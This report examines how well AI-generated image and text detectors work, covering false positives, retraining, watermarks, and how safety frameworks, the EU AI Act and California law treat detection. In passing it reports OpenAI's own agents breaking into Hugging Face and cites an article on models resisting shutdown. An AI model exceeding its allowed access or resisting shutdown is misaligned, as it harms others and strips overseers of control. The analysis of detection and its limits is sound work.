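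Average detection accuracy fell from about 79 per cent for generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38 per cent for those released in 2024. It was 87 per cent for ProGAN and 73 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 24 per cent for Midjourney v7 and 18 per cent for Firefly v4. Generators produce only fakes, so the four figures for individual generators are presumably the share of fakes caught and do not measure false positives.

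The age of the generator may not explain the whole decline. Many of the newer images came from mixed community collections, and ordinary compression alone can make detectors miss fakes. The fixed threshold also contributed. In several cases a detector had an AUROC above 0.8 but an accuracy below 50 per cent, so a different threshold would have improved its accuracy. A few detectors remained almost perfect on many recent generators.

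Ren and colleagues conclude that training data matters more than a detector's design. Their best evidence comes from AIDE, which its developers released in three versions with the same design but different training images. All three were at least 98 per cent accurate on the GenImage dataset, but their accuracy differed by about 50 percentage points on a dataset of images from newer generators. Results for another method, DRCT, suggest the opposite. On images from six diffusion models, changing its training data from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.0 altered accuracy by less than four points, while changing the underlying network altered it by more than 26. The change in training data may have mattered so little because both sets came from versions of the same generator.

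Community-Forensics was trained on unusually varied data, which may help a detector handle generators it has never seen. In *REALIS* (2026), detectors did about as well on generators left out of training as on those included. Average AUROCs were 0.870 for left-out generators and 0.864 for included ones on one part of the test, and 0.853 and 0.865 on another. But the average fell to about 0.75 on a harder set of images, so an unfamiliar generator is only one possible cause of failure.

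Newer generators aren't always harder to detect. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that the detector B-Free scored 98.9 out of 100 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 60.2 on those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and 72.1 on those from its successor, GPT-Image-2.

Detectors that need no training can also have this problem, because they rely on assumptions about how generators work. In *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), eight earlier training-free methods had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.70 on images from GPT-Image-1. The paper's own method reached 0.86, though its developers ran the test.

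### Text detectors on unfamiliar models and human writing

Text detectors can lose more reliability when the human writing changes than when the generator changes. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained five classifiers on HC3, a collection of questions with human and ChatGPT answers. They matched the lengths of the human and AI answers so that the classifiers couldn't use length as a clue. They then tested the classifiers on answers from five small open models whose output wasn't in the training data.

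RoBERTa, the best of the five detectors on HC3, had an AUROC of 0.999 on ChatGPT's answers and between 0.976 and 0.993 on the other models' answers to HC3 questions. It therefore still ranked texts well when the generator changed, at least for these small models.

Baidya and colleagues also tested the classifiers on ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions with answers from people and from another model, Mistral-7B. The table gives approximate false positive rates at a threshold of 0.5, calculated from the paper's accuracies and average scores.

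| Classifier trained on HC3 | AUROC, HC3 | AUROC, ELI5 | FPR, HC3 | FPR, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 6% | 41% |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.958 | 10% | 12% |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 19% | 24% |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.960 | 27% | 27% |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 22% | 85% |

RoBERTa still ranked the texts very well, but it wrongly flagged 41 per cent of the human answers. The new generator can't have caused the increase in false positives, because they depend only on human text. A developer that checked only whether its detector could detect a new model's text would miss this failure.

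Baidya and colleagues attribute DeBERTa's failure to HC3's formal style. This explanation seems doubtful, because 69 per cent of HC3's questions came from the same Reddit forum as ELI5's. Differences in how the two collections were cleaned and formatted could also explain the failure. If so, a classifier might fail on familiar kinds of writing after a website changes how it stores text.

It is also hard to predict which generators' text will be difficult to detect. Baidya and colleagues measured how far each model's answers lay from ChatGPT's in DeBERTa's internal features, expecting the most distant models to be the hardest to detect. The correlations instead linked greater distance to easier detection, although only one of the six was statistically significant.

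Text from the same generator can also become harder to detect when the user changes the settings. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 text detectors and found that different sampling methods, or a penalty for repeating words, could defeat them. A developer therefore needs to test its detector on each model at the settings customers use.

### Retraining and what it does to a threshold

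When a detector starts to miss a new generator's output, its vendor can train it on that output, but the improvement may not extend to other generators. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated scientific figures, the best existing image detector had an average accuracy of 54 per cent. Training on figures from both of the benchmark's generators helped most detectors, but those trained on figures from only one generator still did badly on the other.

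Retraining a detector on new data can make it worse at detecting content from older generators. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, retraining the detector RINE raised its score on GPT-Image-2 from 50 to 68 but lowered its score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 82 to 71.

A vendor could avoid this by training again on all the old and new images together, but the cost rises with every generator. *Continual learning* instead updates the existing network with the new examples while trying to preserve its earlier abilities. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection*, estimate how much an update harms performance on old images as

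forgetting ≈ ½ (θ_new − θ_old)ᵀ H (θ_new − θ_old)

Here θ is the network's weights, and H contains the second derivatives of its error on the old images. For a single weight, the harm is half the curvature of the error times the square of the change, so doubling the change quadruples the harm. The method therefore discourages large changes to the weights that matter most for old images.

The method then blends the old and new weights. The paper's analysis suggests giving the new weights a share of 1/t after the t-th batch of generators, or 10 per cent after the tenth. Samples from a new generator are often scarce, so the method also trains on altered copies of them. Its average accuracy was 92 per cent on 27 generators arranged by release date, from October 2017 to August 2024. *Fleet* (2026) also adapts image detectors using a few examples from each new generator.

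A detector's average accuracy doesn't show whether an old threshold still works after the detector is updated. Suppose a developer flags posts that score above 0.9, which catches 90 per cent of AI posts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. After the vendor retrains the detector on new generators, the same threshold catches 95 per cent and wrongly flags 3 per cent. The vendor can truthfully say that the detector catches more AI text, but if 1 per cent of posts are AI-generated, the share of flags that are correct falls from 48 to 24 per cent.

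The share of posts flagged rises from 1.9 to 3.9 per cent, although the developer's policy hasn't changed. If the developer doesn't know about the software update and estimates the base rate from the old error rates, it will wrongly conclude that AI posts have risen from 1 to 3.3 per cent of the total. The update could then trigger a safety policy that responds to a surge in AI content.

To catch such changes, the developer can keep a fixed set of human-written texts and score them again after every update. With 1,000 texts, the update in the example would produce about 30 flags instead of 10. The developer should also record the exact version of the detector and of the software that prepares its inputs. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit that reproduces published detectors, lists the choice of saved network, image resizing and threshold calibration among the reasons its results can differ slightly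 from the original results. If the vendor runs the detector on its own servers, the developer may need a contract that requires notice of updates, and should make sure the vendor doesn't train on the test texts.

### Text with more than one author

When a person and a machine both contribute to a text, a detector's result depends mainly on who chose the words, not on who had the ideas. Suppose one student writes an essay and has a chatbot polish every sentence, while another has a chatbot write the essay and then rewrites it in their own words. If the second student rewrites thoroughly, a detector is more likely to flag the first student's essay, even though that student did the thinking. These results would be backwards for a teacher who wants to know what the students understood, but they might be correct for a publisher that bans AI-generated prose.

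A June 2026 study in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity* tested four widely used detectors on 160 academic papers. According to NPR, some papers were entirely human-written, some entirely AI-written, some combined human and AI text, and some were AI text that a person had rewritten. Pangram was the most consistently accurate. It detected AI use in 37 of the 40 combined papers and 37 of the 40 rewritten ones.

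Pangram flagged 37 of 40 AI-generated papers that people had rewritten, a detection rate with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 80 to 98 per cent. This suggests that human rewriting often leaves enough of the original phrasing to detect, though much presumably depends on how thorough the rewriting was. NPR doesn't report how many human-written papers Pangram wrongly flagged, and a program that flagged every paper would have scored 40 out of 40. Even if Pangram flagged none of 40 human-written papers, its true false positive rate could be as high as 7 per cent.

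Detecting that someone used AI also doesn't show how much they used it. Baidya and colleagues mixed human words into AI text and found that one small classifier's score fell steeply but smoothly as the human share rose. A threshold on such a score in effect limits how much AI text is acceptable, even if nobody intended to set a limit.

Checking each passage separately can show where the AI text is, but it creates more chances for a false positive. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human passages, the chance that it flags at least one of ten independent passages is

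1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

To keep the rate for the whole document at 1 per cent, the developer would need a rate of about 0.1 per cent for each passage, and the detector would then miss more AI passages.

People may also edit text specifically to avoid detection. Baidya and colleagues had a small language model rewrite AI answers to sound more human. Light rewriting usually made the answers slightly easier to detect, perhaps because the model added patterns of its own. They claim that it always did, but DistilBERT's AUROC on HC3 fell from 0.990 to 0.951. Heavier rewriting lowered it to 0.857 and reduced the share of AI answers that DistilBERT flagged from 99.5 to 67.5 per cent. RoBERTa's AUROC fell only from 0.990 to 0.962. These rewrites didn't target a particular detector. Someone who can check their text repeatedly and keep the version with the lowest score would probably evade detection more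 often.

### Is reliable detection possible in principle?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between human and AI text. For any set of texts, we can compare the probability that a human-written text falls in the set with the probability that an AI-generated text does, and TV is the largest such difference. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text.

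The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The AI produces a text in that set with a probability equal to the true positive rate, and people do so with a probability equal to the false positive rate. The difference between the two rates therefore can't exceed TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

The best conceivable ROC curve starts at a true positive rate of TV, rises in step with the false positive rate until it reaches 1, and then stays there. The area under that curve gives the limit:

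AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent can then catch at most 11 per cent of AI text. If 1 per cent of texts were AI-generated, at most about 10 per cent of the texts it flagged would be AI-generated. A detector can catch 90 per cent of AI text at the same false positive rate only if TV is at least 0.89.

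The formula is true for any two sources of text. Sadasivan and colleagues' pessimism about the future also depends on the assumption that better language models will bring TV closer to zero. They can't measure TV directly for real text because there are too many possible texts, so they trained networks of increasing size on a simple artificial language and compared four sizes of GPT-2 after sorting all tokens into five groups. In both experiments, the estimated TV fell as the models grew.

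But these models were trained only to imitate their training text. Companies train chatbots further to be helpful, which can give them a recognisable style even as their abilities improve. Detection results also put a lower limit on TV, which must be at least a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Pangram's almost perfect results in Epoch AI's test with simple prompts suggest a TV of at least about 0.99 between the human and AI passages, even though the generators were far more capable than GPT-2.

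When the same models imitated particular authors, Pangram missed 10 per cent of the passages, so the lower limit on TV fell to about 0.90. The true TV may have been higher, since Pangram may not be the best possible detector. TV also depends on the prompt and on the human writing used for comparison, so a language model has no single TV value.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but argue that a detector can often examine more than one text. If n independent texts all come from the same source, the TV between complete sets of human and AI texts approaches 1 exponentially as n grows. For a TV of δ on a single text and a desired AUROC of ε, the number of texts needed grows at least in proportion to

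(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

Halving the TV therefore quadruples the number of texts needed.

Suppose, for example, that a phrase appears in 55 per cent of AI posts and 45 per cent of human ones, and that nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) between AI and human posts is then 0.1 for a single post. If a detector counts the phrase across 100 posts from one account, its AUROC is about 0.92, but at a 1 per cent false positive rate it catches only about 38 per cent of AI accounts. To catch 90 per cent at the same false positive rate, it needs about 320 posts per account. If only half of an AI account's posts are AI-generated, the detector needs about four times as many.

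In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. Longer passages also helped several existing detectors. The generators included GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all old by current standards.

The two results are compatible. TV can be larger for longer texts, so Sadasivan and colleagues' formula allows for length, and Chakraborty and colleagues apply the same formula to a set of texts. They disagree mainly about how small TV will become and how much text a detector will have. A moderator investigating an account may have hundreds of posts, but a teacher may have only one essay.

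The reply also assumes that the texts are independent, but an account's posts often share a topic and a style. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to related texts, though detection then requires more texts. A harder problem is that one person's posts are not a random sample of human writing. If someone naturally uses the phrase in the example in 55 per cent of their posts, checking more posts will only raise the detector's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote them. Writers with an unusual style could therefore be worse off under a rule that examines whole accounts.

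With watermarking, the developer no longer depends on whatever differences remain between human and AI writing. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the total variation distance (TV) between watermarked and human text can be high, which raises their limit on AUROC to nearly 1. Text watermarked with SynthID-Text can be as humanlike as unwatermarked AI text, yet someone with the key can still clearly distinguish it from human text. In the earlier example of 800-token texts with an average g-value of 0.52, a threshold with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would catch about 99.9 per cent of watermarked texts.

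A language model would not weaken its watermark merely by writing more like a person. But if a model without a watermark thoroughly paraphrases the text, the detector has to rely on the natural differences between human and AI text, as it does for text that was never watermarked.

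## What do safety frameworks and laws now ask of detectors?

The safety frameworks that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published in 2026 contain no rule that depends on an AI-content detector. European and Californian laws now require developers to make much of their models' output recognisable as AI-generated, mainly through watermarks and signed metadata.

### What the frameworks measure

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on *Critical Capability Levels*. Each level describes the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm in a way the company considers foreseeable. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the use of AI to speed up or automate AI research. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds lower levels for significant but not severe harm.

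DeepMind runs early warning evaluations to see how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level. It sets an *alert threshold* slightly below each level, so that a model should set off the alert before it reaches the level. Staff then assess how close the model is, with outside experts if necessary, and write a response plan. If the model has reached a level for misuse, DeepMind releases it outside the company only after a governance body judges the remaining risk acceptable. That judgement rests partly on a *safety case*, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

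A false alarm in this system mostly means extra analysis for DeepMind. If the model is found to be far from the level, DeepMind may respond by moving the alert threshold. The thresholds are also looser than a cutoff on a detector's score, because they can combine test results with expert opinion. DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

DeepMind's framework doesn't mention watermarks, content provenance or any test of whether content is AI-generated, either as a trigger or as a safeguard. It often uses the word "detection", in reference to capability levels, security intrusions, incidents and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and it uses "provenance" to mean the origin of a model. Its list of possible safeguards against misuse includes monitoring, account moderation and user verification. The list is open-ended,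 so DeepMind could add a detector without changing the framework, but it isn't obliged to.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. It sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. For example, a model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's tests can rule out that a model has reached a new tier, but a worrying result doesn't establish that it has, so experts examine further evidence. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a new tier because it couldn't rule that out.

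OpenAI's framework mentions neither watermarks nor AI-content detectors. The closest it comes is listing "classifiers, automated detection, human review, and investigations" as tools for monitoring released models. That passage is about finding out whether a model needs more safeguards, so these tools are presumably meant to detect dangerous use rather than AI origin. OpenAI also says it may discover safety incidents by reviewing activity outside its own platform. A watermark detector could help there by linking a batch of suspicious posts to an OpenAI model.

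Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes instead of capabilities. Meta identifies the threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome and sets its risk thresholds by how much a model would contribute to carrying one out. The current version covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta uses the word "triggers" for signs of growing capability that prompt further tests. For instance, once a model reaches a certain level of coding ability, staff would normally evaluate its potential for cyberattacks.

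| Framework | What its thresholds measure | Treatment of harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A model's capabilities | An exploratory capability level |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A model's capabilities, in tiers | A risk category without tiers |
| Meta | A model's contribution to threat scenarios | Not one of the three main areas |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes the frameworks of Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI. Capability thresholds are the first element on its list, and none of the threat models in its table depends on whether people can recognise AI output. The comparison dates from December 2025, and developers have since revised several of the frameworks, so it is weaker evidence of their current wording.

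A company whose framework doesn't mention detectors may still address the origin of content elsewhere. Google marks all its AI-generated images, and DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to other safety practices. But neither DeepMind's nor OpenAI's 2026 framework commits the company to holding back a model whose output people can't recognise as AI-generated.

### Manipulation and persuasion

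A detector might seem most relevant to the risk of harmful manipulation, since propaganda often works better when readers don't know its source. DeepMind's level for this risk concerns a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model and add to expected harm on a severe scale. DeepMind calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

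A company can measure this kind of ability only by studying its effect on people. A DeepMind representative told Axios that the company's new tests include studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). A detector instead estimates whether AI generated a text. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a chatbot that identifies itself as AI, and 100 of them change their minds about a vaccine. Another 1,000 talk to a weaker model whose text no detector can recognise, and five change their minds. Under a trigger based on detectability, the company would hold back the second, less persuasive model and release the first.

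Detection could still affect how much harm a persuasive model does. DeepMind recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of such a model, partly because the harm would develop relatively slowly and partly because it thinks "social defenses" against large-scale misuse are viable. It doesn't name these defences, but recognising AI-generated posts is an obvious candidate. If DeepMind means this, part of its reasoning depends on detection that the framework doesn't test. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) already defined the level in the same way. The new version raises only the recommended security, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups.

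OpenAI took persuasion out of its main framework, the Preparedness Framework, when it revised the document in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked persuasion as one of four categories of dangerous capability. OpenAI said that "persuasion risks will be handled outside the Preparedness Framework", through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

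Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated media, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation through the terms of service and pointed out that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Both could be right, because a risk can be serious and still be hard to measure before release, which would make a release trigger a poor way to control it.

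OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework partly reverses the change by listing harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, among four categories of systemic risk. It presumably does so because the EU's code for general-purpose AI models does the same. But OpenAI sets no tiers for this category, so there is no defined level of risk at which it would have to delay a model's release. It thinks monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

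OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It was doing so because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because Astra was approaching the Critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing power. These events and the monitoring concern what models do, so they give no reason to expect the rewrite to add a trigger for output that detectors can't recognise as AI-generated.

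### Voluntary promises to identify AI content

Developers began making promises about recognising AI content before most of them had safety frameworks, and these promises are separate from the frameworks. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to develop provenance or watermarking systems, or both, for audio and visual content from their public systems, and tools that let people check whether a particular item came from the company's own system. The commitments did not cover text or set a limit on errors.

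The British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* before its AI safety summit that autumn. The document treated "responsible capability scaling", the idea behind safety frameworks, and "identifiers of AI-generated material" as separate processes. Its section on identifiers encouraged research into watermarks and databases of AI output. Google DeepMind still cites the document as part of the discussion that informed its framework, but the framework takes up only responsible capability scaling.

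The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, also treat severe risks separately from the identification of AI-generated content. The companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to develop ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, but only as one item in a list of good practices. This item had no threshold and no consequence for failure, so falling short on it wouldn't affect the release of a company's next model.

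### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made a similar promise a legal duty. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

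The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Article 50(4) separately requires the people and organisations that use such systems to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

The main guide to compliance is the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026. Six independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 187 participants. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with Article 50(2). The Commission says signatories may find it easier to demonstrate compliance, because enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code. However, signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

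The Code is separate from the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, under which OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. A large developer may therefore follow one code for managing dangerous capabilities and another for making its output recognisable as AI-generated, though both help it comply with the same Act.

### Two layers of marking

A signatory has to mark most content with both digitally signed metadata, wherever the file format can carry it, and an imperceptible watermark embedded in the content. The drafters require both because they found that no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements in most cases.

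The layers fail in different circumstances. Suppose signed metadata survives on 20 per cent of images that people repost, and a detector can still find the watermark in 90 per cent. If the failures are independent, at least one mark survives on

1 − (0.8 × 0.1) = 92%

of the images. Most of the protection in this example comes from the watermark. The metadata mainly adds detail and a check that anyone can carry out without a secret key. In practice, a platform that strips metadata may also compress the image and weaken the watermark, so the two failures will probably coincide more often than the calculation assumes.

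Ordinary copy-and-paste text can't carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark when such text is longer than 200 tokens. It allows for the possibility that the watermark may be less reliable than in very long text. Text inside a PDF or a Word document counts as "containerised" and needs both a watermark and metadata. If a user copies a paragraph out of the PDF, only the watermark goes with it.

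A developer may also keep a log of its model's output, or a database of *fingerprints*, short descriptions it can use to recognise altered copies of an image or recording. The release rule proposed by Knott and colleagues would have allowed a private log as the detection tool. Under the Code, logging or fingerprinting alone is not enough. A signatory could replace the two layers with one or more other techniques if it shows the authorities that the replacement performs at least as well.

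Signatories must also try to preserve metadata already attached to files that users give to their systems, and must generally prohibit users from deliberately removing it. For openly licensed models, a warning in the documentation is enough. The Code encourages developers to build watermarking into the model, which helps other companies that use the model in their own products. But someone who runs an open model on their own computer may be able to disable the watermark despite the warning.

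### Access to the detector

Because a mark helps the public only if people can test for it, the European Commission's Code requires signatories to offer a free detector for each kind of mark they use. They can run an online service, distribute software, or publish a specification that others can use to build a detector. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if their detector is expensive to run, but they may not charge regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society organisations.

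Signatories must normally give the general public access to the detector if the public may see the content. The main exception is for watermarks in copyable text. Detectors for these watermarks may give misleading or low-confidence results, so signatories may restrict them to verified experts with a legitimate need until the technology improves. Anthropic's private preview of its detector for Claude's text follows the same pattern.

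This exception protects writers from amateurs who misread a weak result, but it may also leave a writer accused by an expert of using AI unable to run the same test. The Code partly remedies this by letting anyone with access request a digitally signed copy of a result. The copy includes a hash of the content, a timestamp and an identifier for the detector, but doesn't have to include an error rate. An accuser could pass it on to the writer, who could then at least confirm which text the detector examined and when.

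Every result must indicate whether it came from metadata, a watermark, forensic detection or another technique, as far as this is technically feasible. This is useful because a valid signature and a forensic score warrant very different degrees of trust, and users couldn't tell which they had from a message that said only "AI detected".

The privacy rules limit what a developer can do with a flag. The developer may process an uploaded item only to look for marks and must delete it immediately afterwards, with narrow exceptions such as security, abuse prevention and improvements the user agrees to. Suppose a journalist uploads a suspicious post to a company's public detector, which finds the company's watermark. The company couldn't routinely keep the post and open an investigation into its author. It would need a valid legal basis to use the upload in an investigation, or would have to find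 the post by other means.

When a signatory replaces a detector, the new one must have "the same or better detection capabilities" and still recognise content marked for the old one. This keeps older content recognisable after a software update. But the rule still allows an update that catches more AI content at the same threshold and produces more false positives, unless "detection capabilities" covers false positives too.

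### What "effective", "reliable" and "robust" mean

The Code's definitions of the Act's four requirements differ somewhat from everyday usage.

| Requirement | What the signatory has to show | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can get a detection result and understand it | None |
| Reliable | Low error rates on unaltered marked content and on other content | None |
| Robust | Performance holds up after ordinary processing and deliberate attacks | None |
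| Interoperable | Other people and systems can find and use the detector | None |

*Effective* refers to how well people understand a detector's results, not how accurate those results are. The Code states that no quantitative measure applies and suggests panel studies of how members of the public interpret results. A detector with clear messages could therefore be effective but often wrong, which the separate requirement for reliability is meant to prevent.

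To show that its system is *reliable*, a signatory tests it on content with its own marks and on other content, which may include output from other companies' models. It has to measure how errors vary with the content's length, size, diversity and meaning. Where possible, it must use test items that weren't used to train or develop the AI system. These rules address several faults in published tests, such as results that hold only for one kind of tidy passage. They don't list language as a variable, although a text watermark may be harder to detect in a language where the model has fewer real choices per token.

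The glossary defines "error rate" in terms of the probability that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated. Read literally, that covers only false positives, so a detector that never flagged anything would have an error rate of zero. The rest of the measure also requires accuracy in finding the marks, so signatories presumably have to report misses too. The glossary mentions that the false positive rate can affect trust, but the Code doesn't require signatories to publish it separately at a stated threshold.

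Without a numerical limit, very different systems could qualify. Suppose company A's detector wrongly flags 0.001 per cent of unmarked images and misses 40 per cent of marked ones after compression, while company B's detector wrongly flags 1 per cent and misses 2 per cent. Each company could argue that its error rates are low for the state of the art. If 1 per cent of the images that people check carry the relevant mark, more than 99 per cent of A's flags are correct, compared with about half of B's. Someone who knew only that both companies comply couldn't tell whose flags were more reliable.

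A single numerical limit would not suit every type of content, because one strict enough for images would be impossible to meet for a 250-token text. A fixed limit would also become outdated. But the Code could have standardised how results are reported, for example by requiring the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent for each type of content. Until the authorities endorse common benchmarks, signatories test against internal benchmarks and industry practice, so each company largely chooses its own tests.

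The requirement to be *robust* is much more specific about the tests. Signatories have to consider compression, noise, screenshots, cropping, resizing, changes of pitch and playback through a loudspeaker. For text, the list includes replaced words, lookalike letters, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. Existing text watermarks can't survive all of these changes, least of all translation or thorough paraphrasing. But the requirement applies only "to the extent technically feasible", so a signatory could comply using a text watermark that fails several of the listed tests.

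The Code covers attacks that add a mark as well as those that remove one. Someone might copy a company's watermark onto a genuine photograph to make people dismiss it as fake. The usual false positive rate doesn't measure this risk, because it describes how often unmarked content matches by chance. A detector with a false positive rate of one in a billion could still flag every photograph onto which an attacker had successfully copied the mark. Signatories must assess such attacks, but the Code again sets no numerical standard.

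Signatories carry out their tests before they put a system on the market and regularly afterwards. The law thus comes close to making release conditional on testing, but a developer can meet the condition by documenting adequate marks and detectors for its own output. The law doesn't require that an independent forensic detector be able to recognise that output without marks. If problems emerge later, the Code calls for "appropriate follow-up corrective actions" but doesn't prescribe a suspension.

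### Why forensic detection is optional

Signatories to the European Commission's Code may add a forensic detector for output from their own systems that has lost its marks. According to the Code, this is optional because forensic detectors were "not deemed mature enough to comply with the quality requirements" of the Act and the Code when the Code was published. Developers that offer one must make their best efforts to match the state of the art, and may restrict its results to verified experts.

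That judgement fits the evidence on images. Several published detectors caught almost no fakes after ordinary JPEG compression, so they could hardly count as robust. The judgement is less obviously right for text, where the Code requires a watermark but makes the forensic detector optional. A text watermark may not survive a complete rewrite, while in one small study the best commercial detector caught most AI passages that people had rewritten.

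The drafters could defend the difference in two ways. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their output, which a forensic detector can't do. And a watermark's false positive rate follows largely from its design, whereas a forensic detector's has to be measured again for each kind of human writing. The second reason matters more for anyone who wants to use a flag against a person, because a false positive may lead to an accusation, while a missed AI text leaves a reader uninformed. The Code doesn't require developers to rely on forensic detectors even to inform the public.

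The option is also limited to content from the signatory's own system or underlying model, so a company could comply with a detector that recognises only its own images. Such a detector would be little help to a platform that wants to know whether an unmarked picture was AI-generated.

### Finding the right detector

A negative result from one company's detector doesn't show whether another company's model made the content, so someone with an unfamiliar image might have to try dozens of detectors. The Code requires signatories to make this easier by 2 February 2027 with at least one *interoperability* solution. They can adopt a standard method for sending an item to other companies' detectors, put a publicly readable signpost in the content that identifies the right detector, join a shared detection service, or use something that works comparably well. Signed metadata already has common standards,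 so signatories have to follow those from the start.

Trying many detectors also raises the chance of a false positive, just as checking many passages of one document does. If 20 companies' detectors each wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of human-made images, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will flag about 2 per cent of such images, 20 times the rate each company would report. A shared service that returned a positive result whenever any detector found a mark would therefore need a much stricter threshold for each one. With a signpost, the checker would usually run only the detector it names, and the rate would stay close to 0.1 per cent. Under the Code, signatories that send items to other companies' detectors must not create traffic that reading a signpost would have avoided. Reducing false positives is at least as important a reason to limit such queries, but the Code has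 no provision on correcting for multiple tests.

A shared detector wouldn't resolve some of the concerns of human rights organisations. WITNESS, which helps people document abuses on video, has argued for years that provenance systems should record how a file was made but not who made it, since a name could endanger a person filming the police. It has also warned that detectors work poorly for journalists when footage is compressed or comes from regions and languages that developers neglect. The Code partly meets the first concern by keeping privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata it recommends. To address detector performance, it requires tests under realistic conditions but lets each company decide whose conditions to include.

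### California's detection tool

California's comparable law, the AI Transparency Act, applies to companies whose publicly available generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users or visitors. These companies must offer a free public tool for checking whether an image, video or audio recording came from their own system. They must also put a hidden disclosure in any such content their systems generate and give users the option of a visible one. These duties don't cover text, so the law avoids the difficult compromises over text watermarks in the EU Code.

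The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a 2025 amendment moved the date to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50(2). Large online platforms must show provenance data from 1 January 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer ways to embed it from 1 January 2028. The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Like the European rules, the law sets no maximum false positive rate for the detection tool.

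California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is a separate law that covers catastrophic risks, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with it. The law on detection tools doesn't deal with catastrophic risk, but it has the more definite trigger for cutting off access. If a company learns that a customer has altered a licensed AI system so that it can no longer embed the hidden disclosure, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A detector's result on a single image wouldn't be enough to require this, although repeated failures to find the hidden disclosure could lead the company to investigate.

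## Should a model's release depend on detectable output?

OpenAI has considered detection in its release decisions since 2019, but a poor detection result did not keep a model from the public in any of the best-documented cases.

### GPT-2 and its detector

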